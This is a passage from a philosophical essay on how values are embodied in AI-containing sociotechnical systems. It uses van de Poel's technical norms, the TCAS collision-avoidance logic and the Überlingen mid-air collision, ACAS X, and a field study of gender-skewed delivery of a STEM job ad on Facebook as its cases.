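A turnstile that opens only for people with tags would keep the other packers out of the aisles even if they had never heard of the staff rule. In the other direction, a programmer could turn a staff rule about right of way into instructions for the robots. This translation has its own difficulties, especially when the rule is a law.

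The idea of a technical norm comes from research on normative multi-agent systems, which are software systems of several agents with explicitly represented rules. This field predates the current wave of machine learning. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) contrast the field's classic agents, for which programmers explicitly write beliefs, goals and plans, with agents built on large language models, whose behaviour comes from training and is much harder to inspect. Researchers were therefore writing norms for agents that, in many cases, learned little or nothing.

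Norms can enter such a system in two ways. Designers can specify them offline, before the system runs, and encode them in the agents. Or the agents can acquire norms while the system runs, either by picking them up from their environment or by developing them through interaction with one another or with people. The slow-down rule in the warehouse is an offline norm. If robots that pass on the left happen to lose less time in the first week, and all the robots pass on the left by the end of the month, then passing on the left is an emergent norm.

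Designers also have to decide whether agents can break a norm. In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, Noriega and Plaza describe systems where agents decide for themselves what to attempt, but only attempts that comply with the system's constraints have any effect. An online auction works like this if the software ignores any bid that arrives after closing time. The system can also contain norms that guide agents and enforcers that uphold them. In the warehouse, a speed governor could make speeding impossible, or a monitoring program could record which robots speed and give them fewer jobs.

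The monitored rule fits all five components of the ADICO grammar, including the "or else". But losing jobs deters a robot only if somebody has programmed it to treat lost jobs as something to avoid. The governor makes the robot unable to do what the rule prohibits, so no sanction is needed.

Van de Poel observes that people could probably never design an institution that everyone follows without exception, but that they could in principle design a norm that artificial agents always follow. They may not want to, because if a fire starts, for example, it may be better for a robot to exceed its speed limit and clear the exit. Designers can instead write norms that the agent weighs against other considerations, and van de Poel accepts that a machine needs some room for interpretation to follow the law.

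In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) has stronger doubts about rigid rules. Singh argues that it isn't viable to write constraints that are both inflexible and effective in complex settings, so agents have to govern one another. In one of Singh's examples, a software agent that posts photographs for a user called Alice should make sure that her friends consent before it shares a picture of Alice and her friends. A fixed ban on group photographs would protect the friends but make the agent useless.

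Singh's norms include both social and legal norms, and a software agent that joins a system becomes subject to the norms of its role there. Van de Poel, by contrast, divides rules by whether they work through people's expectations or through running code. The same rule can therefore appear in both categories. For example, "Give way to people carrying heavy loads" could be an institution for packers and a technical norm for robots.

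Van de Poel says a technical norm embodies a value if the human system designers designed the norm for that value and its execution within the system is conducive to the value. His definitions for artifacts and institutions also require them to serve the value *because* of their design. He leaves this link out of the definition for norms but presumably intends it, since otherwise a norm could embody safety by luck, like the lawnmower with the useless guard and the weak motor.

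### From the parts to the whole system

Van de Poel's first, strict definition says that a whole system embodies a value if it is conducive to that value because people designed it for that value. To check whether a system is conducive to a value, one asks whether the value would be realized if all the human and artificial agents followed the relevant institutions, use plans and technical norms.

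Not every part has to embody the value. The warehouse can embody safety even if its shelves contribute nothing to safety and its packers mostly care about getting home on time. Noriega and Plaza give a similar example about city water policy. A city that wants households to use less water for the sake of sustainability might subsidise water-saving devices. A household can take the subsidy, and so serve the policy's aim, without caring about sustainability.

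Few real systems meet the strict definition, because most grow piecemeal. Van de Poel therefore relaxes it, so that a system embodies a value if the components that people designed for that value make the system conducive to it. Designers can then give an existing system a new value by changing only some of its parts.

Van de Poel thinks institutions are often a plausible part to change because they help hold a system together. They regulate how people deal with one another and with artifacts, and affect how people judge the results. Technical norms play a similar role for artificial agents. He tentatively suggests that norms may sometimes be a better place to embed values than the agents themselves, and that designers might make some norms unchangeable so that the values survive as the system changes. Much research at the time tried to build ethics into the agents and more or less neglected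 the rest of the system.

The suggestion depends on how separate the norm is from the agent. If the speed governor is outside the part of the robot that learns, the robot cannot speed, whatever it learns. But offline norms are often encoded in the agents. If the slow-down rule is only a set of learned weights, further training can alter it like anything else the robot has learned. The governor protects the value because learning cannot change it, and an agent can also have fixed parts of this kind. Noriega and Plaza build some values into the agents' decision-making, as automatic behaviour, learned behaviour or reasoning about values, and others into the rules that govern everyone.

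### Controlling how a system changes

The 2023 chapter develops the idea of unmalleable norms. Van de Poel distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences: carelessness by the developers, ignorance that no reasonable amount of care would have removed, and indeterminacy, where the outcome depended on events and choices still to come. Designing a system for good values from the start is mainly a way of taking more care, so it does little about ignorance and indeterminacy. He thinks these two are worse in AI systems because the systems keep changing after release.

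Van de Poel would rather keep the evolution of AI systems under human control, by means of "meta-values", than have machines solve this by moral reasoning. He argues that artificial moral intelligence is a long way off, and that systems built to control their surroundings more closely tend to be complex and tightly coupled, which makes them more vulnerable to surprises. A meta-value limits how a system may change, whereas an ordinary value such as fairness concerns what the system does. His candidates for meta-values include reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency. He wants designers to build them in as hard constraints, for example as technical rules, his later name for technical norms.

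Reversibility suits this treatment well. A system can regularly store versions of itself, so that people can go back to an earlier one if it changes for the worse. Van de Poel does not claim that this would undo all the consequences of using the system. For example, if packers in a warehouse have got used to different routes over the past month, restoring last month's version of the robots won't bring back the packers' old habits.

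Accountability is a harder case because technical norms could secure only part of this meta-value. Code can log every change, but it is up to institutions to settle who answers for the changes and who else has the standing to demand an answer.

Van de Poel leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off the list because what counts as fair or harmful depends on context and may change. He also thinks systems should often stay open to deliberate human changes, even at some risk of misuse. He does accept some loss of freedom for the sake of safety, as with a chain saw whose lock-out switch lets it run only if the user holds it safely. Keeping systems open to human changes is compatible with immutable meta-values only if "immutable" means that the machine's own adaptation cannot alter them. If people couldn't alter them either, a mistake in a hard constraint would be permanent.

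Kudina and van de Poel restate the five-part model in their 2024 article and connect it more directly to learning. They point out that traditional sociotechnical systems learn and adapt through people, while AI systems also have technical elements that learn. They add that if AI does bring new fundamental parts, it will change existing systems more deeply than other innovations have. In an energy system, for instance, it could allow real-time trading but also create new vulnerabilities.

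Their account of values is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 definitions. They write that values guide people in morally problematic situations but are also products of people's dealings with technology, which can challenge old values and suggest new ones. *Bias in the Machine?* interprets them as saying that values are not fixed norms to be translated into code. Under the 2020 definitions, one holds a value fixed and checks whether a system serves it. One can combine the two views by fixing the value for a particular check and repeating the check when people's understanding of the value changes. But then a robot may stop serving safety without having adapted at all, because people have come to expect more of safety, and the definition of disembodying does not cover that case.

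### Which of the extra parts depend on learning

Van de Poel argues for the two extra parts because machines lack intentions and because they adapt. The argument uses both reasons throughout, but they are independent, and only adaptation involves learning.

A machine can't count as a human agent or follow an institution directly because it lacks intentions. If this reason is good, it applies to every computer. If the warehouse replaced its robots with simpler ones that run on fixed routes, they would still need a rule, working through code, about which robot goes first at a junction. The rule settles how two robots behave towards each other, so it is more than a feature of one robot's design. The warehouse would therefore need something very like a technical norm even though its robots don't learn.

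The junction rule does the same job in the same way whether or not the robots also learn. One could object that technical norms by definition regulate artificial agents and so cannot exist without them, but then the difference would be only one of wording.

A machine that adapts can't count as an ordinary technical artifact, because a use plan works only if the artifact's behavior stays much the same over time. If a robot revises its own rules, someone can follow the use plan exactly and get a different result. The fixed-route robots don't have this problem, so they are technical artifacts, however sophisticated their programming.

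It therefore matters how much of AI adapts. Van de Poel defines AI systems as systems that carry out tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them, and he explicitly includes old rule-based programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* is broader still and includes machines with only limited abilities to learn. Bădică and colleagues describe one rule-based program, MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections with if-then rules that its developers gathered from human experts. New knowledge had to be added by hand. MYCIN was AI on van de Poel's definition, but it was not an artificial agent in the narrower sense because it did not revise its own rules. This conflicts with his claim that artificial agents set AI systems apart from other systems. He can't keep both that claim and the broad definition unless he loosens "adaptive" so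 much that it also covers thermostats.

Language models are a less clear case. Bădică and colleagues explain that a model can use a new fact from a user's prompt for the rest of the session, but the next user gets no benefit from it. To change the model itself, developers have to retrain it. Many agents built on such models also have a long-term memory that carries information between sessions. So the same system may be adaptive within a conversation but fixed between conversations, unless someone adds a memory. Levels of abstraction help to distinguish these cases. Lasting changes that no designer checks matter most for the question of disembodying.

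The lack of intentions also fails to distinguish artificial agents from artifacts. Van de Poel's first table puts technical artifacts in both columns because they have functions as well as physical structures. But people also design artificial agents and give them functions. A purely physical description of a warehouse robot would include how its wheels move but not that it is for carrying shelves. It would also omit the values the robot embodies, which on van de Poel's own account depend on what its designers meant it to do. Artificial agents therefore have a dual nature as well, and so do the technical norms that people write.

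The table seems to mix the question of whether a thing has intentions of its own with the question of whether one has to mention somebody's intentions to say what the thing is. On each question, artifacts and artificial agents get the same answer. If machines have no intentions, artificial agents differ from people in that respect, but they differ from other machines only in that they adapt.

Emergent norms raise a separate problem, because van de Poel's definition requires that human system designers designed the norm for the value. A norm that robots develop by themselves therefore embodies no value, however useful it is. For example, nobody planned the robots' habit of passing on the left or the pedestrians' habit of keeping to the right, and both prevent collisions. The pedestrians' habit embodies convenience because people adopted it partly for that reason. The robots' habit embodies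 no value because robots lack intentions and so have no reasons for adopting it, regardless of how they learned it.

One of two ways around this relies on redesign. Van de Poel holds that an artifact can come to embody a value nobody intended if people later notice the effect and redesign the artifact, or even just its use plan, with that value in mind. If engineers notice that passing on the left prevents collisions and keep the norm for that reason, it could start to embody safety even though the code has not changed. This fits his view that two physically identical artifacts can embody different values if they have different use plans.

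The other way is to design the process that produces the norms. *What values should an agent align with?* describes work by Montes and Sierra, who automatically synthesize systems of norms according to the values these promote. People don't write these norms by hand, but they choose the value that guides the search, so it seems fair to say that they indirectly designed the resulting norms for that value. The same could hold for robots whose engineers rewarded them for avoiding collisions. But if the engineers rewarded only speed and a safe habit emerged anyway, the design condition would not be met.

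Harmful effects are harder to accommodate. Van de Poel discusses a recommender system that traps users in filter bubbles, though its designers never wanted it to. He denies that the system embodies disrespect or untruth. But he says that if the harm is systematic, the designers are obliged to design against it, and the system fails to embody the positive values of respect and truth. The same would apply to a discriminatory norm that emerged among artificial agents.

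Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, would drop the reference to designers' intentions and look at which actions an artifact makes more likely in the circumstances. On that view, a norm's origin would matter less than what the norm makes agents likely to do. Van de Poel replies that without the design condition, a bread knife would embody killing, and artifacts would embody far too many values. That is a good reason to want some restriction, but it doesn't show that the restriction should be designers' intentions, because a bread knife does not systematically lead to killing, whereas the recommender system does systematically produce filter bubbles.

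### Changing one part at a time

Under the relaxed definition for whole systems, a system embodies a value only if it serves the value because of the components that people designed for that value. Van de Poel does not say how to establish this causal link. One natural reading, which goes beyond his paper, is to test whether the system still serves the value when one component is changed and the rest are held fixed.

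In the lawnmower example, removing the useless guard leaves the mower as safe as before, but replacing the weak motor with a good one makes it dangerous. The mower's safety therefore depends on the motor, which its makers chose to save money, and not on the guard, which they designed for safety. This is the conclusion van de Poel and Kroes wanted.

In the warehouse, one could switch off the slow-down rule and leave the robots, the tags and the staff rule as they are. If robots then run into people, the warehouse's safety depends on that norm. One could then restore the norm and install robots that have learned in some other way. If nobody gets hurt, safety doesn't depend much on what the original robots had learned. Together, these results would support van de Poel's suggestion that norms are the better place to embed values. If the warehouse stayed safe without the norm but not with different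 robots, that would count against his suggestion.

The result can depend on the replacement, because removing a norm is a different change from making it stricter. The definition concerns what people designed for a value, so the best comparison is usually with the component they would have made without that value in mind.

The test only shows what a value depends on. Safety in the warehouse also depends on the electricity supply to the tag readers, but that doesn't mean the power company designed its network to keep packers safe. One still has to check separately what people designed each part for. The test also doesn't show how much each part contributes. The slow-down rule is useless without the tags, so removing either one would make the warehouse dangerous, and it would be pointless to ask which of them contains the safety.

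Backups can make the test misleading. If the robots have both a slow-down rule and a bumper that stops them on contact, and each is enough to prevent injuries, removing only one causes no injuries. A tester who removed them separately would conclude that neither matters. The tester has to remove both, then restore them one at a time.

Holding the other parts fixed is also difficult when they adapt. Without the slow-down rule, packers may become more careful and robots may learn new routes. An embodied value results from people and machines following the existing rules, so testing for it requires keeping the packers' behaviour constant and freezing the robots' learning. To find out which values the changed warehouse would realize in practice, both packers and robots must be allowed to adapt, which can give a different answer.

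Few owners of a working system would allow either experiment, but researchers can run both in a simulation. Noriega and Plaza propose a similar approach for water policy. They model households as autonomous agents, simulate each policy from the same starting conditions, and compare the results against goals such as lower water use per person. They can change either a subsidy or the households while keeping the other fixed.

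## Aircraft collision avoidance: machines that follow shared rules without machine learning

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a real counterpart to the warehouse robots that give way to each other without learning. It is an on-board computer that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. The United States has required it on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats since the end of 1993. When two equipped aircraft meet, their computers exchange messages so that they instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Engineers wrote the rules by hand, and the rules don't change in flight. Because TCAS doesn't use machine learning, any need to describe it in terms of artificial agents or technical norms must have another source.

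### How two units choose opposite directions

A TCAS unit needs no help from the ground. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and successive replies show how fast the other aircraft is approaching. Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, gives the basic formula for the time left:

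τ = R / (−dR/dt)

Here R is the distance and dR/dt is its rate of change, which is negative while the aircraft approach each other. Above 20,000 feet, the unit issues a traffic advisory when τ falls below 48 seconds, so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. If τ falls below 35 seconds and the vertical gap is too small, it issues a resolution advisory such as "climb, climb". The pilots then have to fly the manoeuvre. The design assumes they start within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

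Before choosing a direction, a unit checks whether the other unit has already transmitted its choice. If so, it must choose the opposite direction. If not, it chooses based on the geometry of the encounter, preferably so that the paths don't cross, and transmits its choice. Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same moment, in which case the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

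This looks very much like a technical norm. It fits the ADICO grammar: any unit that meets another (attributes) must (deontic) choose the opposite direction (aim) once the other has announced a choice (conditions). Like the warehouse's speed governor, it has no "or else". Engineers wrote the rule for safety, and a unit that never met another would not need it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, also publishes a specification that manufacturers must follow. That specification is an institution because it guides people.

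### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace that controllers in Zurich managed. The official German accident report, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), reconstructs what happened.

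One controller was working alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had disconnected the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his radar, and he was busy with a late Airbus. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich but could not get through.

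| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | traffic advisory | traffic advisory | |
| 21:34:49 | | | orders the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | advisory to climb; crew begins to descend | advisory to descend; captain begins to descend | |
| 21:35:03 | crew continues to descend | | repeats the order |
| 21:35:10 | | advisory to descend faster; captain complies | |
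| 21:35:19 | | crew reports a "TCAS descent" | misses the report |
| 21:35:24 | advisory to climb faster; crew still descends | | |
| 21:35:32 | collision at 34,890 feet | collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people died. Both units had worked as designed. When they issued the resolution advisories, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which left 36 seconds. The Tupolev was about 50 feet higher, so its crew got the advisory to climb.

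A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out to the Tupolev's pilots that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order to descend and mistakenly said the other aircraft was to their right, when the Boeing was on their left. He thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not spoken first.

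### Conflicting rules for the crews

The Boeing's operator clearly prohibited its crews from ever manoeuvring against a resolution advisory. The Tupolev's manual described visual lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guide was no clearer, since it described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control yet required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance.

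ICAO's own rules had the same problem. Under its operating procedures, advisories assisted pilots, who kept full authority to choose what to do. ICAO had put its warning against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory in an annex that consists mainly of technical specifications. It also barred controllers from trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilots had reported an advisory. That rule depended on a radio call, because the units did not signal controllers directly. The Boeing's crew made the call 23 seconds after the advisory.

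A near-collision in Japan had shown the danger seventeen months earlier. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes how a controller confused two flight numbers and ordered a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's crew followed his order instead of their advisory to climb, while a DC-10 followed its own advisory to descend. The pilots could see each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people.

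The elements of the Überlingen case sort into the five kinds of part as follows:

| Kind of part | In the Überlingen case |
|---|---|
| **Human agents** | the two crews and the controllers |
| **Technical artifacts** | aircraft, transponders, radar, telephones |
| **Institutions** | ICAO's rules, the operators' manuals, the custom of leaving one controller alone at night |
| **Artificial agents** | the TCAS units, if an agent need not adapt |
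| **Technical norms** | the rule for choosing opposite directions, and the conditions for reversing them |

### Changing one part of the accident

Nobody can rerun the accident with one part changed, but investigators simulated or worked out several variations:

| What changes | What stays the same | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Tupolev's crew follows the advisory to climb | both units, the Boeing's crew | safe separation |
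| The units have better rules for reversing an advisory | the Tupolev's crew descends, the Boeing's crew follows its advisories | sufficient separation |
| The Boeing gets no advisory and stays level | the Tupolev's crew descends | the Tupolev passes several hundred feet below |
| The controller orders the descent a minute earlier | both units, both crews | no resolution advisory at all |

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the first two variations for the BFU. TCAS could already reverse an advisory in 2002, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, among other conditions. The two aircraft descended at almost the same altitude, so they never met that condition. Ladkin thinks the conditions were wrong, since the aircraft stayed on a collision course throughout. The BFU explains that engineers had added them to prevent frequent reversals,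 which would have reduced pilots' trust in the system.

The third variation comes from Ladkin, who uses it to argue that TCAS helped cause the collision, because without an advisory the Boeing would have stayed level. The argument seems correct for this encounter, but it does not show that flying is safer without TCAS, because in many other encounters no controller would have stepped in.

The outcome also depended on timing. Clancey, Linde and colleagues (2013) simulated the scenario for NASA in *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations*, and the outcome varied between runs. In one run, the controller intervened earlier, the Tupolev was already descending when TCAS reacted, and the Boeing got an advisory to climb. In another, close to the real accident, the aircraft crossed less than 50 feet apart. In a third, they crossed more than 600 feet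 apart, even though the Tupolev's crew ignored their TCAS advisory.

Better institutions or better technical norms could each have prevented the Überlingen collision without a change to the other. But the old units keep the aircraft apart if both crews follow their advisories, whereas a reversal achieves nothing unless at least one crew obeys it. Following the advisory is a good rule only because the units choose opposite directions, since otherwise two obedient crews could descend into each other.

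The case also exposes a gap in van de Poel's test for a whole system. The test assumes that everyone follows all the relevant rules, which the Tupolev's crew could not do in 2002. If the institutions contradict each other, the test gives no answer until somebody decides which one takes priority.

### Repairs to the rule and to the equipment

ICAO made that decision before the BFU had finished its report. On 1 October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller ordered, unless doing so was too dangerous. According to the FAA, ICAO's council adopted stronger operating procedures on 13 March 2003, which applied from 27 November. The emphasis was on pilots following the advisory and not manoeuvring against it. ICAO also set a new standard for what airlines' operations manuals had to contain about collision avoidance.

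Ladkin objected to making compliance mandatory because researchers had proved the algorithms correct for encounters between two aircraft, but not for every encounter between three. He also describes how a careful pilot could have reason to disobey. The controller's mistake about the direction implied that there was another aircraft that TCAS was not displaying, and a pilot who believed this might think it safer to descend. The Tupolev had begun descending before the controller made that mistake, so it cannot explain the crew's first decision, and Ladkin does not claim that it does.

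His example is still a fair warning against a rule with no exceptions. But the BFU thought that pilots have no better basis than the advisory for a decision in those seconds. Another reason to limit their discretion is that a crew that disobeys also endangers the other aircraft, whose advisory is based on the assumption that both crews will comply.

The equipment took longer to change. Engineers had developed a better reversal rule before the accident, but version 7.1 of the software came out only in June 2008. It allows more reversals when two aircraft climb or descend together. It also replaces the instruction "adjust vertical speed", which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction, with "level off". MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated the new version and describes both changes as correcting potential safety problems.

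### ACAS X: rules that a computer worked out

Katz (2025) lists TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, among the collision avoidance systems that regulators have validated and accepted. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* added ACAS Xa, the version for large commercial aircraft, to the international standards in November 2022. The European Union (2025) requires turbine aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers to have either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa.

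For TCAS, engineers wrote down the conditions for each advisory. For ACAS X they wrote a model of how encounters develop and a list of costs, and a computer worked out which advisory is best. The model describes an encounter by the vertical gap between the aircraft, their climb or descent rates, the time until they meet, and any advisory already in force. It also gives the probability of each way the encounter might continue. A near-collision has a very high cost, while an unnecessary alert or a reversal has a much lower one. The computer starts from the moment when the aircraft are closest and works backwards, calculating the expected cost Q of giving advisory *a* in situation *s*:

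Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

The first term is the immediate cost. The sum covers every situation s′ that might follow, weighted by its probability P, and assumes the unit will then choose the advisory a′ with the lowest expected cost. Engineers store the results in a table. In flight, the unit estimates its situation, allowing for measurement errors, and looks up the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

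Like a written rule, this table stays the same from one flight to the next, and regulators can test the version that aircraft will carry. But it is produced more like a learned policy, because nobody decided the individual entries. If engineers find a bad advisory in a simulation, they usually adjust the costs or the model and recompute the table. The table can still meet van de Poel's design condition, because people wrote the model and chose the costs for the sake of safety.

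Engineers have also trained neural networks to reproduce such tables in less memory. Such a network is made by machine learning, but it adapts no more than the table does unless someone keeps training it. For the five-part model, whether a machine keeps changing matters more than whether it learned its rules.

ACAS X units still coordinate with other units, including older TCAS ones, by transmitting their chosen direction and keeping it compatible with the direction they receive. Optimisation replaced much of the logic inside each unit, but people still wrote the rule for coordination between units.

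### Is TCAS only an artifact?

A defender of the three-part model could reply that the model needs no new kind of part to explain this. A TCAS unit does not revise its own rules, so it is a technical artifact with a function and a use plan, which is to follow the advisory. Two units are compatible in the same way as a plug and a socket. On this view, the accident happened because people had contradictory use plans for equipment that worked.

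The reply is right about artificial agents, at least if they must be able to adapt. In *Creating Order in Hybrid Systems*, Weyer (2005) calls TCAS a multi-agent system, perhaps the first to contribute to an aviation catastrophe. But he counts even very simple devices as agents if they sense their surroundings and follow fixed internal rules, a loose definition that also covers thermostats.

This argument is less convincing about technical norms. A TCAS unit changes what it does in response to a choice the other unit has announced, whereas a plug does not respond to a socket in this way. Someone could inspect each unit on its own, find that it gives sensible advice, and still not know whether two of them would advise both aircraft to descend, so the rule between them has to be checked too. A defender of the argument can call this rule a feature of one large artifact spread over two aircraft,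 but someone still has to design and check it.

Even automation without learning therefore requires something like technical norms wherever machines have to coordinate faster than people can talk. It also requires new institutions, because people need to know whether to obey the machine or another person when the two disagree. It does not require artificial agents in the narrower sense.

Learning could make a TCAS unit unsafe after it has passed its tests. Current units don't learn, so a unit gives the same advisory in the same encounter no matter how many flights it has made. A unit that kept learning might learn that some crews ignore advisories and adjust its advice to the other crew, which could have helped at Überlingen. But two units with different experience might also come to treat each other's announcements differently. Engineers would then have to prevent learning from changing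 the coordination rule, or keep testing every pair of units that might meet.

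## A job-advertising auction and the objection that values are not in the parts

The rules in TCAS exist for safety, so after a collision investigators can ask which rule failed. Online advertising is a harder case. In 2016 a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) advertised on Facebook to men and women alike, but Facebook showed the ad to men much more often. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), who ran this test with the website, looked for the cause in *Algorithmic Bias?* and found no sign that anyone had meant the ad to favour men.

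### The field test

The ad consisted of a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". Lambrecht and Tucker ran the same campaign in 191 countries, aimed at everybody over 18. The website offered the same maximum price per click for men and women, initially 20 cents. It paused a campaign at the end of the day its total audience passed 5,000 people. In 29 mostly richer countries, the ad did not reach that many people within a week, so the website raised its offer to at most 60 cents.

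| Age | Times shown to men | Times shown to women | Extra showings to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% |
| **All** | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 28% |

These figures count how many times the ad was shown. They understate the gap in people reached because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did. On average, the ad reached 228 fewer women than men in each age group of each country, a large gap given that the average group of one sex was only 616 people.

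Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men, at an average rate of 0.167% against 0.131%, which counts against the idea that Facebook's software had learned that women don't click on such ads. Women were also easy to find on Facebook, where they made up 59% of active users. Lambrecht and Tucker used World Bank figures on women's work, schooling and legal equality to check whether the software had picked up local prejudice. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached was not significantly smaller in countries where women were better off.

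They also considered whether Facebook was trying to get the same number of clicks from every group, and rejected the idea because clicks varied widely between age groups. This reasoning is less convincing for men and women, who clicked almost the same number of times (3,570 and 3,507).

They favour price as the explanation. Whenever someone opens a page, Facebook holds an auction among advertisers for the space on it. The result depends on the bids and on a score for how likely the person is to respond to each ad. Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids Facebook recommended to advertisers, which averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The difference was largest for women aged 25 to 44. Other advertisers may have good commercial reasons to pay more to reach women. At one online retailer, for example, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to put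 something in their shopping cart.

The website, however, paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that it lost more of the expensive auctions because it had set the same maximum for everyone. The click rates fit this explanation. If Facebook predicted clicks correctly, the ad should have scored better with women, so its poorer results with them point to stronger competition. But Lambrecht and Tucker could not see how the software worked, and call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

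They got similar results in smaller tests on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram. The gap was widest on Instagram, which showed the ad 9,595 times to men and 1,560 times to women. Men also clicked more often there, so predictions about clicks may have contributed to the gap.

### How neutral parts can give an unequal result

The advertising system contains all five kinds of part, provided that the software revises its own predictions:

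| Kind of part | In the advertising system |
|---|---|
| **Human agents** | the website's staff, other advertisers, Facebook's engineers, users |
| **Technical artifacts** | phones, servers, the ad itself |
| **Institutions** | employment law, Facebook's ban on aiming job ads at one sex, retailers' habit of paying more for young women |
| **Artificial agents** | the software that predicts clicks and spends advertisers' budgets |
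| **Technical norms** | the rule that picks the winner of each auction |

An example with invented prices shows how these parts can produce a gap. Ten men and ten women open a page, and four of the women are under 45. A job site bids 6 cents for each of the twenty people. A shop bids 8 cents for each woman under 45 and 4 cents for everyone else. The highest bid wins, so the job ad reaches all ten men but only six of the women. The job site bids the same for men and women, and the auction rule ignores sex. Only the shop's bids depend on sex, and its only aim is to sell things.

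Raising the bid helps only if the job site can afford it. Suppose it bids 9 cents for everyone, and the winner of each auction pays the loser's bid. Reaching each of the four younger women then costs 8 cents and reaching each of the other sixteen people costs 4, so reaching all twenty costs 96 cents. If the site has only 64 cents, software that buys as many views as possible will buy the sixteen 4-cent views and leave out the same four women.

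| What changes | Men reached | Women reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 |
| The job site bids 9 cents and has 64 cents to spend | 10 | 6 |
| The job site bids 9 cents and has 96 cents to spend | 10 | 10 |
| The shop bids 4 cents for everyone | 10 | 10 |
| The platform adds 3 cents to the job site's bids for women under 45 | 10 | 10 |

Fixed bids and a fixed rule are enough to produce the gap in this example without any machine learning, though software that learns could find the cheap views without anyone telling it where to look. Reading the code would not reveal the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker say that a regulator who inspected Facebook's algorithm would probably have found only software that kept advertisers' costs down.

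### The objection that values cannot be in code

Johnson and Verdicchio use this case in the journal *AI & Society* to argue against the idea of embedding values in AI. They distinguish between AI as a computational artifact, such as an algorithm, a program or a robot, and AI as a sociotechnical system, which also includes the people who write the programs, prepare the data and act on the output.

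They define a value as something that people regard as important. This makes a value an abstract social idea, and they think it makes no sense to look for one in a string of zeros and ones. Even a variable for a user's sex depends on people agreeing that 0 stands for male and 1 for female. Bias is even harder to find in code, because nobody can observe it until the program runs and somebody interprets the results.

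Johnson and Verdicchio also reject the idea that values are embedded in the wider system, even though that system includes people. "Embedding" suggests that a value is a fixed thing that someone can insert, but people keep reinterpreting their values. Respect for persons, Johnson and Verdicchio write, had no connection to medicine until the 1970s, when people began to take it to mean that doctors must get patients' informed consent before using them in experiments.

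Technology can prompt such changes, and scholars call this mutual influence co-production. Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and shut down within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. They argue that Tay was racist only as a system that included those users, and that it also gave the word "racism" a new meaning.

The job ad is perhaps a clearer example of co-production. The website's ad was gender-neutral in that the website asked Facebook to show it to both sexes. Once people know how the auction works, they can also ask for neutrality in who sees the ad. American employment law already separates treating applicants differently (disparate treatment) from using a neutral practice that harms one group more (disparate impact). But Lambrecht and Tucker report that it was not legally settled how this distinction applies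 to targeted advertising.

### Does van de Poel put values in the code?

Johnson and Verdicchio also object that it is hard to tell whether van de Poel thinks values are in the code or in how the code works with the social parts of a system. To them, he seems to believe that designers put values into an AI system by repeatedly redesigning its code.

Van de Poel's rounds of redesign can involve more than changing code, however. If a system embodies the value its designers intended but does not realize it in practice, he suggests changing how people use the system. If the system does not embody that value, he calls for a new design. When harm comes from consequences nobody foresaw, designers may have to revise the values they aim for.

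His definitions also cover more than the code. An artifact includes its use plan, and a technical norm embodies a value only if running it *within the system* serves that value. For a whole system, he asks what would happen if people and machines followed all the relevant rules. Kudina and van de Poel later say explicitly that designers should consider both the technology and how it will function in the larger system.

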